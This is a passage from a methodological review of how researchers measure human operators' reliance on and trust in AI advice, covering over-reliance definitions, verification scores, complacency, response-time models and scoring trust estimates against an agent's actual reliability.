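Researchers have not agreed on which of these trials count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found three competing definitions. Ten experiments used what they call the traditional view, which compares the final answer with the advice and ignores the first answer. Ten used the scores from Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a "dominance" view, which classifies each trial by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful.

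Two kinds of trial show how far apart the definitions are:

| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |

The first row covers an operator who makes a mistake alone, sees the agent make the same mistake and keeps the answer. On the traditional view, this counts as over-reliance, even though the advice didn't change the answer. There is some reason to count it, because the advice may have made the operator more confident in the wrong answer or discouraged a second look. But we can't tell from the log alone whether the operator would have kept the mistake anyway.

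The over-reliance rate depends heavily on how it is defined, so a reader comparing papers might mistake a difference in definition for a difference between operators. In the worked example, the operator accepted 13 of 20 wrong recommendations, which is a rate of 65 per cent on the traditional definition. Counting only trials in which the operator's initial answer was right gives 7 out of 14, or 50 per cent. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides those 7 trials by all 38 initial disagreements, which gives 18 per cent.

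Their list of formulas needs checking before use. It inverts the fraction for weight of advice, so an operator who barely changed their estimate would appear to have given the advice enormous weight. Its fraction for relative self-reliance has the same sum in the numerator and denominator, so it would always equal 1.

Two-stage designs are now standard in this research. Twenty of the 22 experiments used sequential decisions and four used a single stage, as a few papers reported both. The tasks included hotel reviews, medical diagnosis and loan approval but not supervising vehicles, and most participants were crowd workers. The scores have therefore been tested little under the conditions that transparency researchers usually study.

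### What to compare the result with

An accuracy of 81 per cent means little without a benchmark. One benchmark is the operator's accuracy without the agent, taken from the first answers or from a separate unaided block. Another is the agent's accuracy without the operator. Schemmer and colleagues say that a group shows appropriate reliance only if it beats both. The operator in the worked example passes by one trial, despite accepting half of the wrong advice that contradicted a correct first answer. The hotel-review participants did not pass, because they were not significantly more accurate with advice than without it.

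Under an older benchmark, reliance is appropriate if it produces the best results overall. Schemmer and colleagues attribute this view to Wang and colleagues (2008), who considered automation that is right 99 per cent of the time and a person who is right 50 per cent of the time. By this standard, the person should always follow the automation, including the one time in a hundred when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues accept this reasoning if the agent's errors are random, because nobody can then spot them, but they think people should judge each case separately if the errors follow a pattern.

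The two ways of judging reliance can contradict each other. If a team does better than the operator alone but worse than the agent alone, the operator should apparently have followed the agent more. But many of the team's wrong final answers may be incorrect acceptances, which suggests that the operator should have followed the agent less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that published experiments have produced this contradiction.

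They resolve it by separating how often an operator follows the agent from whether the operator picks the right occasions. Their reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the operator goes with the agent, the same quantity as the switch fraction in a two-stage design. They then compare the operator's performance with three others:

- The baseline is the better of the operator alone and the agent alone, here 80 per cent.
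- The benchmark is the performance of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and makes the best possible use of them. If the case always contains enough information to settle a disagreement, this is 94 per cent.
- The constrained benchmark is the performance of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the agent exactly as often as the operator did.

The operator in the example followed the agent in 25 of 38 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker with the same quota would follow it in all 24 trials where it was right and in one where it was wrong, and so get 93 per cent. The framework divides each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 14 points:

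reliance loss = (94 − 93) / 14 = 0.07

discrimination loss = (93 − 81) / 14 = 0.86

The operator followed the agent almost exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker would, but on the wrong occasions. Telling this operator to trust the agent less would help little, but a display that made the agent's mistakes easier to recognise could improve performance by up to 12 points.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations had not improved performance, and the original paper suggested that over-reliance was the reason. Participants followed the system more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

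Another reanalysis covered an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. The agent was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers. Operators in such a task have almost no opportunity to show good judgement by overruling the agent. An experimenter can avoid this problem by measuring unaided performance in a pilot study.

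These results depend on how much an ideal decision-maker could know. If nothing in the worked example showed who was right in a disagreement, the best policy would be to follow the agent all 38 times, which would give an accuracy of 80 per cent. An operator who followed it 25 times would be under-relying by that standard, but slightly over-relying by the 94 per cent benchmark.

Guo and colleagues cannot observe this limit directly when every case is a different text. Their main analyses use an upper estimate that treats the right answer to each case as knowable, which could inflate the discrimination loss. They report that a more cautious estimate, based on groups of similar cases, supports the same conclusions. Transparency researchers who use scripted agents can assess this limit more easily, because they know what the display contained and whether it was enough to expose each error.

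### When the operator can't decide first

Asking for an answer before the advice may change the behaviour being measured. Operators must work through a problem they might otherwise have left to the agent, which could make them better at catching its mistakes. They may also feel committed to an answer once they have given it. When the hotel-review participants saw only the verdict and disagreed with it, they switched less than a third of the time, but there was no single-stage group to show how much of this was due to commitment.

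The best direct evidence among the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed comes from Fogliato and colleagues, whose participants estimated whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the agent's recommendation immediately, while others made a prediction first and then revised it. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy, false positive rate or false negative rate. This is reassuring, but accuracy is an insensitive measure of reliance. If the operator and the agent are about equally accurate, an operator could follow the agent much more often in one design than in the other and still get the same number of answers right.

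The result may also not carry over to supervisory work. Fogliato's participants judged one profile at a time, whereas an operator with several vehicles uses an agent partly because there is no time to solve every problem alone. Having to decide before seeing the agent's suggestion on every mission would remove much of that benefit. In the convoy experiments, asking participants for a route before each of RoboLeader's suggestions would have warned them that a suggestion was coming. The method also doesn't suit tasks where the operator watches an agent work and steps in only if something looks wrong, because the operator has no initial answer to give.

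An alternative is to have operators, or a comparable group, do some of the same missions without the agent. Let h₁ be their unaided accuracy on missions where the agent's advice is right, and h₂ their unaided accuracy where it is wrong. With H as the correct acceptance rate and F as the incorrect acceptance rate from ordinary single-stage missions, the scores in a two-option task are:

relative AI reliance = (H − h₁) / (1 − h₁)

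relative self-reliance = (1 − F) / h₂

In the worked example, these formulas give (0.925 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.75 and 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50, the same values as the two-stage log. The operator who covered the agent's window would get 0 and 1, which is correct because the advice did not influence her.

The method gives averages for a group and can't identify the missions on which a particular person changed their mind. It also assumes that operators never abandon their own answer when the agent agrees with it, and that the unaided missions are as difficult as the aided ones. If operators do the unaided missions first, the practice may improve their skill before they meet the agent, so the experimenter should vary the order or use separate groups.

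Neither method fully separates skill from reliance when the display is transparent. An operator who sees a bar graph of the agent's calculation may become convinced that the agent is right, or may notice a patch of rain they had overlooked and use it to solve the problem themselves. Schemmer and colleagues expected explanations to work partly by teaching people something new about the case. Both routes turn a wrong first answer into a right one and raise relative AI reliance. To separate them, an experimenter could give another group the same facts about the rain without any recommendation and count how many correct their answers.

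## Verification behaviour and response times

An operator can accept a correct recommendation after checking it carefully or without checking it at all, and the response log looks the same either way. Researchers need a record of what the operator consulted between the agent's recommendation and the decision to tell the two apart. Response times are easier to collect, because almost every experiment can record them, but they are much harder to interpret.

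### Recording what operators look at

The simplest way to measure verification is to log which raw data the operator opens. This suits displays that already keep information behind tabs or buttons. The experimenter lists the items that bear on each recommendation, puts each item behind its own button, and records when the operator opens and closes it. Only items opened before the operator responds count, since later ones can't have influenced the response.

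Most transparency displays show everything at once, so the operator has nothing to open. An experimenter can then mask the information, covering each item until the operator asks for it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Its tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stay hidden until the operator clicks on one, which reveals it for 10 seconds. An experimenter could mask the agent's reasoning in the same way to learn on which missions operators want to see it.

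Masking changes how people check information, because each check takes a click and the operator has to remember one number while opening the next. Someone who would glance at an open graph may not bother to uncover a hidden one, so a masked display probably underestimates how much people would check in normal use.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) used a related design in research on unmanned vehicles, letting operators set the level of transparency themselves. Researchers can log these choices to see when operators want more information, but the log is weak evidence of whether the information helps. If operators request it mainly on difficult missions, their accuracy could be lower on those missions than on the others, even if the information improved their decisions every time.

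Eye tracking does not require changes to the display. The operator looks at a series of dots so the software can calibrate the camera. The camera then records where the eyes point many times a second, and the software groups the moments when they hold still into fixations. The researcher draws a boundary around the transparency panel and counts the fixations inside it between the recommendation and the response.

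Wright and colleagues used an eye tracker in their convoy experiments, but only to look for signs of mental workload over whole missions. In Experiment 1, participants averaged about 4,800 to 5,100 fixations depending on the display, and the differences were not significant. These totals don't show whether anyone read the agent's reasons. The researchers had recorded gaze coordinates, so they could have counted fixations on the agent's message window, though they had complete eye data for only 36 of the 60 participants.

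A fixation on the right number doesn't prove that the operator took it in. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at their flight-management system's mode indicator and still made errors about the mode.

### The verification score

Researchers can summarise these records in a verification score:

verification score = necessary checks made / necessary checks needed

The number of checks needed comes from an analysis of the task. In the earlier example of two vehicles, time carries 80 per cent of the weight and rain lies on one path. In a masked version, an operator would have to make five checks, opening the weights, the two travel times and the conditions on each path. One who opened only the weights and the two times would score 3/5, or 60 per cent. That score doesn't mean 60 per cent protection against the agent's error, because the rain is shown in one of the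 two unopened items.

Two operators can have the same average verification rate but fully verify different numbers of recommendations. Suppose each receives ten recommendations that need four checks apiece. One makes every check on nine recommendations and none on the tenth. The other skips one check on each of four recommendations. Both complete 36 of 40 checks, or 90 per cent, but the first fully verifies nine recommendations and the second only six. The share of fully verified recommendations is therefore worth reporting as well.

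Transparency can also change how many checks the operator needs. With a bar graph of the agent's calculation, an operator might need only the graph and the conditions on the two paths to find that rain is missing from the calculation. An operator who opened those three items would have fully verified the recommendation, but would score only 2/5 against the original list. Without a separate list for each display, a display that reduces the number of checks needed will appear to make operators careless.

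### Checking without noticing

Manzey and colleagues, who credit this way of measuring complacency to a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, used it in two experiments with the life-support simulation. In the first, 56 engineering students had to order the right repair whenever a fault occurred. Fourteen worked unaided. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed each fault and, in some groups, also listed the necessary actions or carried them out once the student agreed. The researchers warned these students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

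While the aid was right, the students made 93.5 per cent of the necessary checks, and this figure did not change significantly over three 40-minute blocks. Over the same blocks, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, mostly because they had learned which ones they could safely skip. An experimenter who counted all useful readings would have seen a decline and might have mistaken it for complacency.

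The score was lower when verification took more work, averaging 97.6 per cent for faults that needed only two readings and 91.1 per cent for those that also required the student to intervene in the system. Students whose aid carried out the repairs were the most likely to skip these interventions, although most still opened the readings.

Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. The students who caught it did not have significantly higher verification scores, but they spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid. Those who missed it kept to their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some students had looked at the evidence without seeing what it meant.

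To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. The students then had to report what they had checked and what the readings were. Eleven had accepted the diagnosis, six of them without making all the necessary checks. The other five had made all of these checks, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had gaps in their recall.

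This supports the idea of looking without seeing, though the evidence comes from four people. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow was low. They may have paid too little attention to the reading or reconstructed it afterwards from the diagnosis they had just accepted. Recording their answers before they saw the diagnosis would rule out the second explanation, but it would also change the task.

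Seeing the aid fail made students check more. Among students who worked through the longer sessions, those who had seen it fail at the start made 97.4 per cent of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others. Across the whole experiment, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The article's chi-square test gives p < 0.03, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 0.049.

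The kind of failure people experience may also affect what they check. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 participants, some of whom were exposed during training to faults that the automation missed. These participants became less complacent about the alarm but not about the aid's diagnoses, and they accepted wrong diagnoses as readily as before. An experimenter who measured only one kind of checking could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

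### When it is rational not to check

Researchers have often inferred complacency from missed failures. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked participants to do two manual tasks in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, participants were much worse at noticing the automation's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had alternated between low and high. The researchers concluded that constant reliability induced complacency.

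Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for a missed signal when poor system design may be at fault, in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. They propose comparing operators with an ideal one who divides attention in the best possible way, and calling them complacent only if they check less often than the ideal operator would. Even the ideal operator will miss some failures, because nobody can watch every display at once.

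The argument is easiest to see for a single recommendation. Let p be the agent's reliability, d the chance that a check exposes a wrong recommendation, L the loss from accepting one, and C the cost of checking. If checking never leads the operator to reject good advice, it is worth the effort when:

(1 − p) × d × L > C

Suppose an operator loses 100 points for accepting an error, each check deducts 5 points, and checks expose 80 per cent of errors. If the agent is right 75 per cent of the time, a check saves 0.25 × 0.8 × 100 = 20 points on average, so the operator should check every time. If the agent is right 95 per cent of the time, a check saves only 4 points on average, less than the 5 it deducts. The saving equals the deduction at 93.75 per cent reliability, and above that the best verification score is zero.

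A verification score measures how complete the checking was, not whether that much checking was sensible. Experimenters who treat any score below 100 per cent as complacency assume that checking takes little time and effort or that errors are very serious. In a task with several demands, checking also takes attention away from the others. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) conclusion, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

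Models of ideal monitoring do not all imply that operators should check a more reliable machine less. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, which assigns penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation, found that the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. The two results are compatible if the penalty for checking is small enough. If each check in the example above lost the operator half a point, checking would be worthwhile up to a reliability of 99.4 per cent, so the ideal operator would treat agents with 75 and 95 per cent reliability the same way.

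The formula also assumes that the operator knows p. An operator who believes that a 75 per cent reliable agent is right 97 per cent of the time would expect a check to save 2.4 points, and would skip it. That decision is reasonable given the mistaken belief, so telling the operator to be more diligent would not address the belief itself. Skipping checks can also sustain the belief if the operator gets no other feedback about the agent's errors.

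Operators can save effort by checking selectively. In the 2024 Australian vehicle experiment, recommendations labelled "somewhat confident" were wrong four times as often as those labelled "highly confident", so checking them was about four times as likely to catch an error. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that operators took longer over the less confident recommendations and rejected more of both the wrong ones and the correct ones. They may have checked these recommendations more thoroughly, but hesitation or a general reluctance to agree could also explain the results. A log of what they looked at would have helped to separate these possibilities.

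### What a short response time can mean

Operators in the same experiment decided faster with the high-transparency display than with the low-transparency one. They were also more accurate and reported less workload, so they probably weren't just rushing. The bar graphs may have made the agent's reasoning easier to understand, or just made the relevant information quicker to find.

If the operators had become less accurate, the same reduction in time would have looked like blind trust or haste. Other measures can help to distinguish these explanations:

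| Reason for a quick response | Necessary checks | Responses to the agent's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Fewer made | More acceptances, whether the advice is right or wrong |
| Haste | Fewer made, or made hurriedly | More errors with both kinds of advice |
| Easier comprehension | As many made, with less time on each | Accuracy stays the same or improves |
| A clearer display | Less searching, and perhaps fewer needed | Accuracy stays the same or improves |

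These patterns are only a guide, and several causes can operate together. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students whose aid carried out the repairs took about 21 seconds to order the correct repair, compared with about 28 seconds in the other aided groups. They also skipped more of the interventions needed to verify the most complex faults, so part of the time saved may have come from less thorough checking. They were no more likely than the others to accept the wrong diagnosis, but with only 14 students in each group, a difference could easily have gone undetected.

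Some response times depend more on the system than on the operator. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which the most automated aid acted on its own unless the operator vetoed the action within a fixed interval. Agreeing sooner did not shorten the interval. Operators using this aid spent longer cross-checking its diagnoses than those using a less automated aid, perhaps because they had to wait anyway.

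### Decision times in the convoy experiments

These are Wright and colleagues' average times in Experiment 1 for the decisions where the agent's suggestion was wrong, with the number of participants in brackets:

| Response | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect acceptance | 8.04 s (18) | 6.09 s (11) | 7.90 s (14) |
| Correct rejection | 7.47 s (14) | 7.49 s (20) | 8.14 s (18) |
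| Overall, as first reported | 3.82 s (20) | 2.96 s (20) | 3.41 s (20) |
| Overall, as reported later | 7.63 s (20) | 7.20 s (20) | 7.89 s (20) |

The first set of overall times is inconsistent with the separate times for accepting and rejecting. If a participant takes about 8 seconds to accept and about 7 to reject, their overall average can't be 4. The group averages cover slightly different people, but that could hardly halve the overall time. Wright and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Their later comparison of the two experiments gives more plausible overall times, so the times of 3 to 4 seconds are unsafe to use as they stand.

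The later comparison also changes some of the component times. Incorrect acceptances are still quickest when the display gives the reason without its age, at 6.09 seconds in both comparisons. The other two times rise from 8.04 to 8.72 seconds and from 7.90 to 8.94 seconds, so the difference is larger in the later comparison.

Wright and colleagues suggest that the average time of 6.09 seconds for incorrect acceptances could indicate less deliberation and potentially complacent behaviour. This average differed significantly from that for the suggestion-only display (p = 0.032), but not from that for the display with reason and age (p = 0.087). However, the display with the 6.09-second average also produced the fewest incorrect acceptances, and the average is based on about 23 decisions by the 11 participants who made this error.

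Showing the reason may have prevented the slow errors and left the quick ones. Suppose half of the incorrect acceptances without it come from uncertain participants who take 10 seconds and half from confident ones who take 6, so the average is 8 seconds. If the reason helps all the uncertain participants reject the suggestion, the average for incorrect acceptances falls to 6 seconds, although nobody has decided faster. To find out whether people sped up, the researchers would have to compare the same participants, or comparable decisions, with and without the reason.

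Decision times are also harder to interpret because the clock started when the agent alerted the participant, who then had up to 15 seconds to acknowledge the message. After that, the simulation paused until the participant made a choice. A long decision time could therefore mean that the participant thought carefully or was searching a camera feed when the alert arrived. Recording separate times for the acknowledgement and the choice would distinguish these.

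In Experiment 2, where participants also had information about the alternative route, the pattern reversed. When the display gave reasons but not their age, participants took an average of 14.37 seconds to accept a wrong recommendation and 11.25 seconds to reject one. Wright and colleagues interpret the longer times as a sign of errors in judgment rather than complacency. This is reasonable, but the difference was not significant among the 12 participants who made both kinds of response (p = 0.146).

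Wright and colleagues interpret speed in different ways elsewhere in their report. They treat a slight fall in overall decision time as a possible improvement when accuracy has risen, and acknowledge before Experiment 2 that a short time could mean either complacency or an easier task. Their flexibility is understandable, since an average time can't show which explanation is right. But with this flexibility, almost any result could fit the complacency hypothesis unless the researchers specify beforehand which pattern would count against it.

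### Separating caution, bias and speed of processing

Researchers can learn more from response times by using evidence-accumulation models, which analyse them together with choices. In a common version, the operator gathers evidence for and against the recommendation, accepting it if the running total reaches an upper boundary and rejecting it if the total reaches a lower one. The evidence is noisy, so the total sometimes reaches the wrong boundary.

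In the diffusion model, the distance between the two boundaries represents caution. An operator who sets them further apart needs more evidence before responding, and so takes longer and makes fewer errors. Bias is represented by a starting point closer to one boundary than the other. The drift rate represents speed of processing, measured as how quickly the evidence moves towards the correct response on average. The model accounts separately for the time spent reading the message and pressing the button.

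Signal detection theory uses only operators' choices, so it can't distinguish a cautious operator from one who processes information quickly. Both may discriminate well between good and bad advice, but the cautious one will be slower.

To put this in numbers, let the boundaries lie at +b and −b and the starting point at s. The drift rate v is positive for correct advice and negative for wrong advice, and the random variation has a variance of 1 per second. Then:

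probability of acceptance, A = (1 − e^(−2v(b + s))) / (1 − e^(−4vb))

average decision time = (2bA − b − s) / v

An invented operator with b = 2, s = 0 and a drift rate of 0.4 accepts 83 per cent of correct advice and takes 3.3 seconds on average, not counting reading and clicking. The table compares this operator with three others, each of whom differs in only one respect:

| Operator | Correct advice accepted | Time with correct advice | Wrong advice rejected | Time with wrong advice |
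|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83% | 3.3 s | 83% | 3.3 s |
| Less cautious (b = 1.5) | 77% | 2.0 s | 77% | 2.0 s |
| Biased towards acceptance (s = 1) | 95% | 2.0 s | 57% | 3.2 s |
| Faster processing (drift rate of 0.95) | 98% | 2.0 s | 98% | 2.0 s |

All three changes reduce the average response time with correct advice from 3.3 to 2.0 seconds, so that average alone cannot show whether a new display made operators hasty, inclined to agree or better at understanding the advice. The values in the other columns distinguish these explanations. In practice, researchers fit the model to the full distribution of times for each kind of response.

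In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Human Error*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) applied an evidence-accumulation model to automated advice. Their 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close to each other, sometimes alone and sometimes with advice that was right 90 per cent of the time. Correct advice made participants more accurate, while wrong advice made them slower and less accurate.

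In the model, evidence for each possible response builds up separately. The best explanation of the data was that advice slowed this build-up for the response that contradicted it. Participants still needed evidence from the aircraft before they could respond, so they were not simply copying the aid. This account of reliance is more specific than an acceptance rate, but it is inferred from choices and response times, and a different model might also fit them.

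Many transparency experiments are too short for this method, including the convoy experiments, which had 18 route decisions per participant. The 2024 vehicle experiment recorded many more decisions, but its task is less suitable than a quick judgment about aircraft. An operator who reads the weights, compares two vehicles and then looks for rain works through a series of steps. If the operator skips one, fitting a model that assumes a single steady flow of evidence may wrongly show a lower level of caution.

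## Scoring trust ratings against the agent's actual reliability

Whether a recommendation is worth checking depends on how often the agent is wrong, which operators can only estimate. Researchers can ask for that estimate and compare it with the agent's record. The result depends on the question they ask, the formula they use and what they count as the agent's record.

Many researchers don't compare trust ratings with the agent's actual reliability. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, yet researchers often measure both by counting how often people follow the agent's advice. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reports a study with no data on the system's performance, so the researchers asked users whether their own trust matched it. Someone who trusts a system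 too much will usually think that trust is justified, so this question will usually fail to detect overtrust.

*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) argues that an overall judgment of whether trust fits the automation is more informative than an objective measurement. Such a judgment is enough to identify a mismatch when a driver distrusts a car that drives safely and obeys the law, but not to show which of two displays brought operators' trust closer to the agent's reliability.

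### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust matches automation. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the automation's capability, and resolution is how far trust changes as that capability changes. Specificity is how finely trust distinguishes between parts of the automation or between situations, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes it as the granularity of trust.

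Lee and See divide specificity into two kinds. Functional specificity means trusting some functions more than others. In the vehicle task, an operator might trust the Recommender's fuel figures but not its handling of rain. Temporal specificity means that trust changes with the situation or over time, as when the operator trusts the Recommender less during a storm.

Questionnaires about "the system" as a whole cannot measure functional specificity. To measure it, the experimenter would need to ask about each function separately and script the agent to be better at some than at others. If the agent's fuel and travel-time figures are equally good, an operator who gives both the same rating may have judged each correctly or may not distinguish between them.

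### Why a rating of 5 out of 7 is not a percentage

Suppose an operator gives an agent a trust rating of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the agent is right 80 per cent of the time. To say whether the operator trusts it too much, a researcher has to turn the 5 into a percentage, and there are several ways to do this:

| Conversion | Result | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| Divide 5 by 7 | 71% | 9 points too low |
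| Treat 1 as 0% and 7 as 100% | 67% | 13 points too low |
| Treat 1 as 50% and 7 as 100% | 83% | 3 points too high |

With two options, an agent that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the last conversion could reasonably treat "not at all" dependable as 50 per cent. The same answer therefore counts as distrust or overtrust depending on the conversion used, which the operator knew nothing about. Operators also have their own standards, and one may give 80 per cent reliability a 6 for choosing a route but a 2 for identifying a threat. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) identifies this dependence on context as a basic difficulty in measuring trust.

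Seven-point ratings can still show whether trust rises when the agent improves. They cannot show whether it has risen far enough.

Measuring perceived reliability avoids having to convert trust ratings to the scale used for actual reliability. The experimenter asks, "Out of 100 recommendations, how many do you think are correct?" and can subtract the agent's actual number correct per 100 from the answer. The answer is only a belief about accuracy, so it leaves out other parts of trust, such as the operator's willingness to depend on the agent when a mistake would be serious.

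The experimenter's instructions can also influence the estimate. Tatasciore and colleagues described an 80 per cent reliable Recommender as "a highly reliable system", whereas the 75 per cent reliable one in the 2024 experiment was described as "only reasonably reliable". Operators who relied on those descriptions could easily give estimates that differed by more than the actual five points.

### Four ways to score an estimate

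Let r be the operator's estimate for a given condition and a the agent's actual reliability in that condition. Three common scores are:

signed error = average of (r − a)

absolute error = average of |r − a|

correlation = how closely r and a rise and fall together across conditions, from −1 to 1

The signed error is positive if the operator overestimates the agent on average. The absolute error ignores direction, so an overestimate in one condition cannot cancel an underestimate in another.

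The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts, uses the outcome of each recommendation instead. Let o be 1 if the recommendation was correct and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (r − o)²

Here r is a proportion, so 70 per cent becomes 0.7. Lower scores are better. Brier's original version adds the errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score in a two-outcome task, so readers should check which version a paper uses.

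As an example, take an agent that is correct on 90 per cent of clear trials and 50 per cent of fog trials, with equal numbers of each. Its overall reliability is 70 per cent. Four invented operators estimate its reliability:

| Operator | Clear | Fog | Signed error | Absolute error | Correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 20 points | undefined | 0.2100 |
| B | 85% | 45% | −5 points | 5 points | 1 | 0.1725 |
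| C | 72% | 68% | 0 | 18 points | 1 | 0.2024 |
| D | 45% | 85% | −5 points | 40 points | −1 | 0.3325 |

Operator A's estimate is exactly right on average but doesn't help A decide which recommendations to check. Operator B's estimates are five points too low in both conditions, but B knows that the agent is less reliable in fog. A paper that reported only signed error would rank A above B and give B the same score as D, who thinks the agent is more reliable in fog.

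The correlation, by contrast, ignores how much the estimate changes between conditions. C barely distinguishes fog from clear weather but gets the same perfect correlation as B, because with only two conditions the correlation can only be 1, −1 or undefined. The slope, which is the change in the estimate divided by the change in actual reliability, is a better measure of resolution. It is 1 for B, 0.1 for C, 0 for A and −1 for D.

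The Brier score combines level and discrimination, and a standard decomposition separates them again:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration penalty − resolution

Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's overall reliability. Here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every operator. To calculate the other two terms, the researcher groups the trials by the operator's estimate. The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between each estimate and the agent's accuracy in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between the agent's accuracy in each group and p.

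| Operator | Uncertainty | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.1725 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.0324 | 0.04 | 0.2024 |
| D | 0.21 | 0.1625 | 0.04 | 0.3325 |

B, C and D all have the same resolution because each gives different estimates for the two kinds of trial. The resolution term gives full credit for any distinction, even a tiny or backwards one, while the calibration penalty accounts for errors in the estimates themselves. Lee and See instead use "resolution" to mean how far trust changes with capability, which is closer to what the slope measures.

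Good resolution does not always lead to better decisions. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, even the "somewhat confident" recommendations were right 60 per cent of the time. An operator who knew this but had no time to check would still do best to accept them, since the alternative plan was right only 40 per cent of the time. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that the confidence labels did not improve accuracy, but that result alone cannot show that operators ignored the labels.

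### Choosing between the scores

The Brier score is noisy in short experiments. B is better informed than A, but in a block of 10 clear and 10 fog trials, A would get the better Brier score by luck about one time in five. An experimenter who scripted the agent can avoid this by comparing the estimates with the agent's known reliability of 90 and 50 per cent instead of with individual outcomes.

But that comparison can be badly misleading when the display is transparent. Suppose an agent is right 75 per cent of the time, and its display lets one operator spot every mistake. When asked how likely each recommendation is to be correct, the operator says 100 per cent for the sound ones and 0 for the flawed ones. These ratings earn a perfect Brier score of 0, but their absolute error against the agent's 75 per cent reliability averages 37.5 points. An operator who said 75 per cent every time would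 have an absolute error of 0 and a worse Brier score of 0.1875.

The two scores differ because the operator is judging individual recommendations, while the 75 per cent describes the agent overall. An experimenter who wants to know what operators believe about the agent should ask before showing them the recommendation. Asking afterwards measures how well they judge the recommendation, and the Brier score suits that purpose.

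### Which figure is the agent's actual reliability?

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) compared trust with several measures of performance. Their 418 British participants each saw 15 images of skin lesions, with a system's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. For each image, they rated their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy. Accurate estimates earned a bonus, which gave participants a reason to think carefully without rewarding high or low trust.

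The researchers compared these answers with the system's general accuracy and with its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score on the cases each person saw. Precision is the share of melanoma warnings that are right, recall is the share of melanomas the system catches, and F1 combines the two. The choice of measure affects how well calibrated a participant appears. If, in an invented set of 15 lesions, the system catches five of six melanomas and wrongly flags three of the nine harmless lesions, its accuracy is 11/15, or 73 per cent, its precision is 5/8, or 63 per cent, and its recall is 5/6, or 83 per cent. A participant who answers 73 per cent is perfectly calibrated for accuracy, about 10 points too high for precision and 10 points too low for recall.

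Ventura and colleagues varied the introduction participants received. Some participants saw that small distortions of an image, such as blurring or rotation, could greatly change the system's prediction. This warning was the only introduction that reliably affected calibration, and only for the ratings of individual cases. Calibration did not steadily improve over the 15 cases.

Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the set explained far more of the variation in calibration scores than the introduction did. Part of this could come from subtracting the agent's accuracy in each set from people's estimates. If everyone answered 70 per cent without looking at the cases, people whose set had 60 per cent accuracy would be 10 points too high and people whose set had 80 per cent would be 10 points too low. The set would then explain all the variation in signed error even though it had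 no effect on anyone's estimate. Researchers can check for this by analysing the raw estimates alongside the difference scores.

Participants found it hard to distinguish trust, trustworthiness and accuracy when they rated individual cases. A percentage estimate may therefore capture much of what people mean by trust in a single prediction, and asking all three questions after every case may add little.

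### When operators choose when to use the agent

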